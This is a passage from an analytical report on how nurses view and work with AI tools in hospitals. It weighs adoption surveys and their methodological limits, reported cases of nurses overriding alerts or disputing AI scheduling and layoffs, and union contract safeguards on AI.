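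Perceived risk has the weakest link in both columns. The risk that worried the most Chinese nurses (46%) was a medical dispute in which liability was hard to determine. Yet a nurse who answered one step higher on all five risk statements was only slightly less willing to use AI. Nurses may want the help despite the risk, or they may assume that the hospital will have settled liability before they use the tool. The risk score combines five worries, so the survey does not show the effect of the liability worry alone.

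Trust had the strongest correlation in the meta-analysis, but this may not apply equally to nurses, because Dingel and colleagues had too few studies to compare professions. Eleven of the 17 studies came from Asia and one from the United States. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* reports a coefficient of 0.02 for trust and 0.51 for knowledge of AI. Such coefficients depend heavily on which other variables are in the model. In the meta-analysis, the coefficient for ease of use was positive in the basic model but became slightly negative when the researchers added trust along with either perceived risk or anxiety.

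*Nurses’ Intention to Integrate AI Into Their Practice* (Pare, Raymond and Etindele Sosso, 2025), a survey in Quebec, Canada, had the most careful sampling. The province's professional order of nurses drew 3,000 names at random from its register of more than 82,000. Between October 2023 and February 2024, 312 nurses (10%) responded, and 307 of them completed the questionnaire. Only 27 of them used AI in their practice, and the study's main model covers the 280 who did not.

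Among these nurses, the belief that AI has an important role in nursing was the strongest predictor of intention (0.47). Expected impact (0.19) and trust (0.18) were weaker predictors, and anxiety had no significant effect, perhaps because few respondents felt much of it. The model explained 65% of the variation in intention, but this result is less impressive because some of the predictors measure nearly the same opinion. Belief in AI's role and expected impact, for example, had a correlation of 0.78.

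There appears to be no newer meta-analysis of what predicts nurses' intention. A 2025 meta-analysis, *AI literacy and competency in nursing education*, pooled results on attitudes instead and found an average of 71%. Nurses averaged 63% and students 74%, but the difference was not significant. About 96% of the variation between studies was due to something other than chance, so the average may not describe any particular group of nurses well. *Factors influencing registered nurses’ attitudes toward and literacy in artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, did not pool its results because the questionnaires and samples differed too much. Every included study was cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each person only once.

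Many of the published coefficients also come from students. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, another systematic review, reports that a positive attitude predicted intention to use AI among 210 South Korean students (0.49) and that habit predicted it among 500 Saudi students (0.46). One of its results for practising nurses concerns their intention to stay in their jobs rather than to use AI.

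### Software that recommends and software that decides

None of these surveys asked nurses to compare a tool that recommends with the same tool acting by default. The Saudi survey came closest, with 86.6% of health staff supporting AI as an assistant rather than a replacement. But it didn't ask about delegating responsibility to software that nurses supervise. Staff who oppose replacement may still be willing to supervise, and the survey can't show how many are.

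In a 2024 American Nurses Foundation survey, reported in McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, 18% of nurses thought AI was very risky for improving productivity, and 38% thought so for diagnosis and clinical decision support. This fits the interviews, in which nurses were more willing to hand over paperwork than judgement. However, decision support only assists nurses, so many evidently see a serious risk even when the software just gives advice. The survey did not ask how much greater the risk would be if the software acted.

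The surveys also left out the question of who should be accountable. One nurse who worries about liability may want the hospital to answer for the software's errors, while another may want full control and be prepared to answer for them herself. Both would give the same survey answer, even though their preferences lead to opposite designs.

A survey could settle some of this cheaply by giving nurses different versions of one case. In half of the versions, a sepsis alert would recommend calling the emergency team, and in the other half it would call the team unless the nurse cancelled. Half of each group would read that the nurse is accountable for a wrong call, and the rest that the hospital is. About 600 nurses would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in willingness from 80% to 70% between the two designs, and the Chinese survey had almost three times that many. Nurses would still be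 responding to an imagined tool, but their answers would concern the choice that hospitals have to make.

### Nurses who have the tools at work

American surveys of nurses who already work with AI are less favourable than surveys of whether nurses intend to use it. Most of the American surveys come from companies with a commercial interest.

Black Book Research, a company that polls health care staff about technology, surveyed 202 nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 48% were dissatisfied with how their hospitals had introduced AI. Sixty-three percent said the tools had added tasks without removing any, and 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI outputs. German nurses predicted similar extra supervisory work in interviews.

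Only 38% of the nurses polled felt safe overriding AI. Some of the others may have been unsure rather than afraid, and the figure does not show whether those who felt unsafe feared harming a patient or being disciplined. It still matters for the division of work, because a nurse who is afraid to override AI has little real authority over decisions. In the same poll, 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

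The poll also suggests that software changes how the nurses it monitors behave. Just over half of them had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. A score such as CONCERN, which infers nurses' worry from when they chart, could become less accurate if nurses charted to satisfy another system. A third were less willing to report a near miss, which would leave hospitals with less information about errors, including those the software causes.

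Even if Black Book had chosen its 202 respondents at random, the 38% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. TechTarget gives no sampling method or response rate, so the true uncertainty is larger. Most of the published results are complaints, and if the questionnaire's statements were also worded as complaints, respondents who tend to agree with statements would have made the results look worse. Black Book's interest in the results is less clear. Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), on a related subject, names record-system vendors, AI documentation companies and hospital executives among its intended readers. Some of these readers could use evidence that hospitals introduce AI badly to sell a remedy.

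In the Chinese survey, by contrast, almost 68% of the 291 nurses who had used AI were satisfied and only two were dissatisfied. These nurses may have volunteered to use AI early, while many American nurses had no choice. They also rated their experience of using AI, whereas Black Book asked about implementation. They received the questionnaire through hospital administrators, which may have discouraged criticism even though it was anonymous.

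McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 521 American nurses in February and March 2026. More than 80% thought AI could improve patient care at least somewhat, but only 16% thought it could do so significantly. About 10% were heavy users of AI, and the share was 21% in physician practices and 5% in acute care hospitals. Among heavy users, 70% used AI for clinical decision support, compared with 20% of others.

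McKinsey concludes that hospitals should redesign nursing work around AI, a kind of project that consultancies are paid to advise on. It acknowledges that the results are not meant to be fully representative of nurses. Only about 50 respondents were heavy users, so the figures for them are imprecise.

In the new article, trust in the accuracy of AI was nurses' most common concern, at 33%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses’ top 10 AI concerns* reports that 61% named it in a 2024 survey of 7,200 nurses by McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation. The two figures seem to count different things, so distrust has probably not halved. The new article ranks lack of knowledge sixth at 22% but puts the second most common concern at only 18%, which is possible only if some percentages count a nurse's single greatest concern and others count her top three.

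Incredible Health reports that almost half of the nurses who use AI save little or no time with it. Most of this use has little to do with hospital decision support. According to EMARKETER, 65% use general chatbots and 34% use tools made for health care. Incredible Health is a recruitment company and has an interest in persuading employers that AI affects whether nurses stay.

Estimates of how many nurses use decision support also vary by survey. Incredible Health reports 13%, McKinsey's figures imply about a quarter, and 77% of nurses in the Black Book poll used AI within the health record and decision support. All three surveys date from 2026 and cover American nurses.

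Nurses also differ in how much they trust AI tools. In Nurse.org's survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care, 39% were unsure, and only 19% thought nurses had a meaningful say in choosing the tools. This low trust is compatible with McKinsey's 80%, because a nurse can believe that AI could help patients and still distrust the tool on her ward.

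National Nurses United, an American union that campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, also surveyed its members in 2024. Union members may differ from other nurses, and members with a grievance about a tool are probably more likely to respond. Such a survey is more useful for finding out what can go wrong with a tool than for estimating how often problems occur.

### Who answers, and what the answers can prove

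Even in the Quebec survey, which sampled nurses at random, only one in ten responded. If 70% of those who responded were willing to use AI, but only 40% of those who did not, the true figure for all 3,000 nurses sampled would be 43%. Pare and colleagues found that their respondents matched Quebec's nurses in age, gender and experience, and that late respondents answered much like early ones. Neither check rules out that nurses interested in AI were more likely to respond, and the researchers accept that this may have inflated the links they found.

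Most other surveys have no response rate, because nobody knows how many nurses saw the link. Some papers report a figure that could be mistaken for one. *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* gives an "effective rate" of 97.45%, but this is the share of the 901 returned questionnaires that were valid. Dai and colleagues weighted their sample to match the regional distribution of Chinese health staff and got similar results, but this weighting would not correct for having too many AI enthusiasts in the sample.

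Measuring the predictor and the outcome with the same questionnaire can also make them seem more closely related than they are. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and someone in a good mood may rate both usefulness and intention highly. If a shared influence like this accounted for 30% of the variation in each score, the two scores would correlate at 0.30 even if they had nothing else in common. The statements also overlap in meaning, so a nurse who has just said that AI would improve her work would look inconsistent if she then said she would not use it. Pare and colleagues varied their answer formats to reduce this bias and tested for it statistically, but such tests mainly detect severe cases.

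A single survey also can't show whether trusting AI makes nurses more willing to use it or deciding to use it leads them to trust it. Pare and colleagues recommend following the same nurses before and after training, or while a hospital introduces a tool. This would show which opinion changes first, though a hospital would still need an untrained group to tell whether the training caused the change.

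### From intention to use, and from use to trust

Roughly three quarters of the Chinese nurses were willing to use AI, and 17% had used it. This gap is weak evidence that they were insincere, because nurses may intend to use tools their hospitals don't have. Only about half thought their hospitals could provide the necessary equipment, training and support.

Dingel and colleagues found a very strong correlation between intention and actual use (0.85 after correction for measurement error), but it came from only three samples totaling 478 people. The correlation also shows only whether people who intend to use a tool more than others do so, not whether they use it as much as they intended. If every nurse used a tool exactly a quarter as often as she intended, the correlation would be perfect, but anyone who planned staffing around the stated intentions would expect four times the actual use.

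Nurses can also use a tool without wanting to. When a hospital puts a risk score on every nurse's screen, all of them become users. Login records and alert logs may therefore reflect hospital policy more than nurses' opinions, and some recorded responses will come from nurses who are only trying to clear an alert. UTAUT distinguishes voluntary from compulsory use, but Dingel and colleagues found too few studies to test the distinction.

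Willing and frequent use is weak evidence that nurses' trust is well founded. For example, two nurses might each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and each follow 80. A usage report would show no difference between them, even if one followed only the right recommendations and the other followed some wrong ones.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (out of 80) | 78 | 64 |
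| Wrong recommendations followed (out of 20) | 2 | 16 |
| All recommendations followed | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 96 | 68 |

Nurse A has calibrated trust. Nurse B follows four in five recommendations, regardless of whether they are right, and would have done better by following all of them. The table is based on the assumption that a nurse who rejects a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision. A hospital could tell the two nurses apart only by finding out afterwards which recommendations were right, as researchers do in experiments.

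Some questionnaires count misplaced trust as a good sign. For example, Dingel and colleagues quote the trust item "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service". No diagnostic software is completely accurate, so a well-informed nurse should disagree, and would then score as less trusting. A hospital that used such scores to judge its training could mistake growing overconfidence for success.

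## Disputes and reported cases in hospitals

Reporters have described in detail a few cases of nurses trying to override software on the ward. Surveys can measure how many nurses feel unsafe doing this, but not what happens when they try. The hospitals in these cases present their tools as aids to staff, but the protocols and policies around the tools required nurses to act on alerts.

### A sepsis alert in Nevada

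The fullest account is in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026). Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who coordinates the shift, told Hart to move the patient to a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

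When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that the routine large dose of fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

On the scale by Parasuraman and colleagues, the software had done only the analysis. But the protocol tied the software's result to a treatment, and the charge nurse ordered Hart to give it, so Hart faced much the same pressure as if the software had ordered the fluids. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. That may accurately describe hospital policy, but Hart still needed a physician to end the argument.

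The nurse could refuse to give the fluids, but he could not order anything in their place. If no physician had been within earshot, the patient might have gone without either treatment while her blood pressure stayed dangerously low. A right to override is much less useful to a nurse who can't quickly reach someone authorized to prescribe an alternative.

The alert may have been correct. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, and a patient can have both sepsis and kidneys that cannot handle much fluid. If she had both, the mistake was applying the protocol to a dialysis patient without an exception, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it. Low blood pressure alone might also have led the charge nurse to order fluids. It was Hart's own judgement that the fluids were a danger to the patient's lungs, and the article does not include the charge nurse's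 side.

Overriding the alert also put Hart at greater risk of blame than following it would have. If the woman had died of untreated sepsis, an alert, a protocol and a direct order would all have counted against him.

### Alerts that nurses have to answer

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert a central monitoring team sends to the wards. Mitchell, who is also on the rapid response team, estimates that about half the alerts are false and says that answering them takes nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Kaiser responds that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems.

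Mitchell can decide that a patient needs no treatment, but policy still requires him to spend time evaluating the patient. Having half of alerts correct is also a good rate for these tools, since only about one in five was correct at Stanford's threshold. His complaint is better understood as being about staffing and the policy than about the model's accuracy.

The alerts he describes seem to come from the kind of remote screening that Escobar and colleagues evaluated. Their finding of fewer deaths covers only patients whose scores had reached the alert threshold. It leaves out any harm to a patient whose nurse was away answering a false alert, so Mitchell's complaint and Kaiser's result could both be right.

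Nurses at UC Davis Health, also in California, questioned the BioButton before the hospital introduced it in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. The BioButton is a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, asked how well it would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond. She says managers had few clear answers. They told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but Beebe points out that changes in the vital signs it tracks come late in such a stroke. Slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, which the sensor doesn't measure, may come earlier.

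The alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, and Beebe often followed them up and found nothing. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year. By her account, nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. UC Davis says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Scientific American reports no harm to a patient. The hospital had kept its existing monitors running during the pilot, so it could compare the two systems and easily return to the old one.

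In all three accounts the nurse's doubts appear justified, partly because of how such stories reach the press. A nurse who overrode a correct alert and lost the patient is unlikely to call a reporter, and one who followed a wrong alert may never find out. If nurses in one state overrode 1,000 alerts a year, a reporter could find three who had been right whether 50 or 500 of the overrides were mistakes. One credible case is enough to establish that a protocol can turn a displayed warning into an order without any change to the software, and these cases do that. But they don't show how often it happens, or whether patients would be safer if nurses overrode more alerts.

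### What union nurses told AI Now

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) tried to look beyond single incidents to the whole range of software nurses encounter. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre critical of the AI industry, published their report in November. In *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, the institute calls its health research "action-oriented" and lists worker dignity and democratic accountability among its concerns.

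Between April and June, Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, and about 60 nurses attended a workshop in September, according to *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. Unless some nurses came more than once, the groups averaged two people, which makes them closer to joint interviews. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. The union doesn't reject AI altogether, but Mills Rodrigo's *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (2026) ranks it among organised labour's earliest and most forceful critics of the technology. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common the reported experiences are.

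Their inventory lists tools that nurses named in the focus groups and others from industry and news sources, sorted by workplace function. It leaves out fixed-rule scores, such as the Braden scale for pressure injuries. This is reasonable in an inventory of AI, but a protocol can require nurses to follow a Braden score just as strictly as a learned model's output. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell which complaints are specific to AI and which would apply to any score that a protocol requires nurses to follow.

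Wells and Park illustrate the inventory with "Susan", a fictional nurse whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She encounters at least eight kinds of AI in twelve hours. She can't find anyone able to override the schedule, a virtual nurse at an unknown location sends her to a patient at risk of falling, and she checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors. A discharge program fails to recognize one patient's accent, and he throws a shoe at the screen. Because Susan is a composite, no hospital can confirm or dispute the account of her shift, and the figure of eight is not an average across real shifts.

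One participant, Alex, a nurse in Nevada, said his hospital had replaced the sitters who each watched one patient at risk of falling. A single remote worker now watched patients in five facilities. Alex thought this person was in Oregon but did not know how many patients they were watching. A remote worker who sees a patient getting up can't take his arm as a sitter would, and can only call someone. The ward nurse then has to go to the patient, and she can't judge how far to rely on the remote worker without knowing how many other patients that person is watching.

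Wells and Park also examine Oxevision, a camera system that estimates heart and breathing rates. They found it in British psychiatric units and two behavioural health centres in Colorado. None of the interviewed nurses had used it, so the focus groups provide no direct evidence about working with it. LIO, the manufacturer, says it works with hundreds of inpatient facilities in Britain and the United States.

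The third tool they study in depth is Epic's charting software. Susan must find the errors in text she did not write, which suggests why charting tools worry nurses. Omissions are harder to find. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* gives two examples from a nurse named Breslin, whose hospital had replaced the conversation between emergency and ward nurses with an automated report. He once entered a patient's room without a mask because nobody had told him the patient had COVID. Another report didn't mention that a new patient had a weakened immune system, when Breslin was also caring for patients with COVID.

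A right to override would not have helped Breslin, because the reports contained nothing he could have rejected. He needed to be able to question the nurse who had looked after the patient. Nurses also forget things in conversation, and the missing facts may never have been in the record, but a colleague can answer questions that the report does not cover.

Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors. Their introduction cites a 2024 survey by National Nurses United and the Scientific American article in support. The claim is plausible, but these three sources do not amount to three independent findings. The ANA does tell nurses that they remain accountable. Nurses more often lack a statement from their employer of what the hospital and the vendor are responsible for.

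### A schedule that nobody could change

Some of the strongest complaints concern Timpani, scheduling software developed by the hospital company HCA Healthcare and the data company Palantir. Timpani doesn't make treatment decisions, but staffing determines whether nurses have time to check the tools that do. It plans shifts 30 days ahead using forecasts of patient demand and nurses' preferences, and more than 130 HCA hospitals use it. Nurses told AI Now that Timpani had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift seriously understaffed. A month earlier, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) had reported similar complaints from several locations.

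Luke, a psychiatric nurse in Missouri, said that nobody at his facility could change the published schedule, and that staff could reach the Nashville team that controlled it only through the app. HCA says nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients need it. Both accounts could be accurate if local leaders have the power but rarely use it, or if nurses don't know whom to ask. HCA could settle much of the question by publishing how many schedules local leaders changed, at which hospitals and how quickly.

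HCA also says that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences, and that 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool. The objection is fair in that such a group cannot show how often problems occur. But one preference in 50 still goes unmet, and because the 98% figure is an average, the unmet preferences could fall on the same few nurses. The figure also doesn't measure whether a shift had enough staff.

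### Writing the nurse's role into a contract

Nurses can bargain over these matters before anyone is harmed. In January 2026, about 15,000 nurses went on strike at several private hospital systems in New York City. Mills Rodrigo reports that some carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse". The Yeshiva World's *NewYork-Presbyterian Nurses Ratify Contract, Ending 41-Day Strike* reports that 93% of union members at the last of the three major systems approved a three-year contract. The contract included staffing improvements, raises of more than 12% and safeguards on the use of AI.

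In October, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that runs until October 2029 and covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners. Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026) reports that the contract contains the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) also describes the agreement as a first. AI was probably not the main issue. CBS News' *Allegheny General Hospital nurses vote to authorize strike, plan informational picket* gives staffing, retention and benefits as the reasons for the strike vote, and the hospital's owner welcomed the contract as evidence of its commitment to competitive pay and benefits.

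Goldstein gives the aims of the Pittsburgh agreement but not its clauses, and general aims leave much to the wording. The reported cases suggest what the clauses would have to settle:

- **Override.** A promise to respect clinical judgement would help a nurse in Hart's position if it barred discipline for a reasoned refusal and required a prescriber to respond at once. It would also need to cover the protocol, since that was what the charge nurse was enforcing. In a 2024 union survey that Advisory Board (2024) summarises, 40% of nurses who worked with such scores could not change them to reflect their own judgement. A clause could give them a place to record a disagreement.
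- **Notice.** The union contract at UC Davis already let Beebe request a formal discussion before the BioButton arrived. She could ask her questions, but the contract did not produce clear answers. A stronger clause would oblige the hospital to provide test results and response times before nurses start using a tool.
- **Replacement.** A staffing ratio limits how many patients each nurse has. If software saves an hour a shift, the hospital can't use that hour to give her another patient beyond the limit. The ratio does not help nurses who have no patients assigned to them.

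The last of these gaps matters because the first major dispute after the New York strike concerned nurses who worked away from the bedside.

### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

Marilyn Shuler had worked at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, for almost 40 years, the last six in utilization review. Nurses in this job examine patients' records and show insurers that care is medically necessary. When Shuler and 11 colleagues returned from a strike in February, they had to start using software from Datavant to send patient information to insurers. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* reports that they expected to use it only until they had cleared the backlog from the strike. They were still using it months later, and in July Montefiore laid off all 12 of them.

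The New York State Nurses Association says software replaced 12 nurses at Montefiore. The hospital denies this, calling the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson described Datavant's tools as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, but did not say whether it uses AI. Datavant calls it an AI platform on its website. Thubron's article, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, presents the union's version as fact in its headline but includes the hospital's denial.

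The order of events fits the union's account but doesn't prove it, since a hospital may also cut jobs to save money after an expensive strike. It would help to know who does the rest of the work now. Shuler told The Guardian that her job often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning. If other staff have taken over those discussions, Montefiore has divided the job between software and colleagues. If nobody has, insurers may refuse to pay for more of the care that patients need. Comparing refusals before the strike and after July would give some indication of whether this has happened, if the mix of patients and insurers had not changed much.

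Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse on the union's executive committee, says the layoffs violate the new contract. Whether they do could depend on what the contract counts as AI and whether its safeguards cover administrative tools. The hospital calls the program nonclinical, perhaps so it can argue that the safeguards don't apply. But when a nurse tells an insurer why a patient can't safely go home, she uses clinical judgement even though she is not treating anyone.

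The two sides also disagree about notice. A union representative told the nurses on 6 May that the hospital planned to eliminate their positions, and Thubron reports that all twelve received 45-day notices. Shuler says the notice was not proper. The nurses' work had changed about three months before they learned that their jobs were at risk. For nurses to influence how a hospital divides the work, a notice clause would therefore have to apply when the software arrives, not only when layoffs are planned.

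Most disputes over AI in nursing concern a nurse who is held responsible for more than she controls. At Montefiore, the utilization review nurse has left, so if the software omits a fact and an insurer refuses to cover another day in hospital, the patient has no such nurse to ask why. Responsibility passes to whoever now supervises the submissions, and it would be wise for the hospital to name that person.

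### Hospitals that involve nurses earlier

Some hospitals involve nurses before they buy or launch a tool. At Mount Sinai Health System in New York, any employee can propose one. A wound-care nurse suggested a tool that predicts bedsores, and Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who now leads Mount Sinai's digital work, told Scientific American that many staff use it, partly because the wound-care nurse trains her colleagues. Their use of the tool doesn't show that its predictions are good, since a respected colleague's enthusiasm could persuade nurses to trust a poor tool as easily as a good one. But they can also go to her when the tool is wrong.

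The same system also uses a more contested tool, Sofiya, an AI agent that phones patients before heart procedures. The director of the heart catheterisation lab says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. That is about nine hours a week, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified to the City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If the 200 hours do not account for this checking, the real saving is smaller. In the Associated Press' *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Roschelle Fritz, a nursing researcher at UC Davis, questioned whether chatbots suit the very sick people who receive most American health care.

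Nurses can also correct a design made for physicians. An unrelated hospital, Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach, is testing software that drafts notes from speech. The software worked for physicians because they talk with patients during a visit, but nurses do much of their work in silence. According to TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI*, nurses in the pilot wrote scripts and practised describing their examinations aloud. The hospital started with head-to-toe assessments because they are fairly predictable. It has no figures yet on time saved, but its chief nursing officer says patients now ask more questions about what the nurse has found.

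Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, had doctors but no nurses on his team until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing them over doctors when the two disagree, because nurses know what really happens on the ward. This is a sensible rule for designing workflows but would be a poor one for judging accuracy, since the Ohio State experiment suggests that people can't reliably tell a good prediction from a bad one by looking at it.

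Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, names Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic as health systems where workers shape AI investments and the design of tools. Two of the three also appear in the complaints above. HCA says its own clinical and nursing leaders led the design of Timpani, yet Luke knew of no one at his facility who could change a shift. Nurse leaders and bedside nurses have different jobs, and a schedule that saves a manager hundreds of hours may still give a nurse six shifts in a row. To know whether a tool works for bedside nurses, a hospital has to ask them, and keep the old arrangement running long enough to act on their answers.
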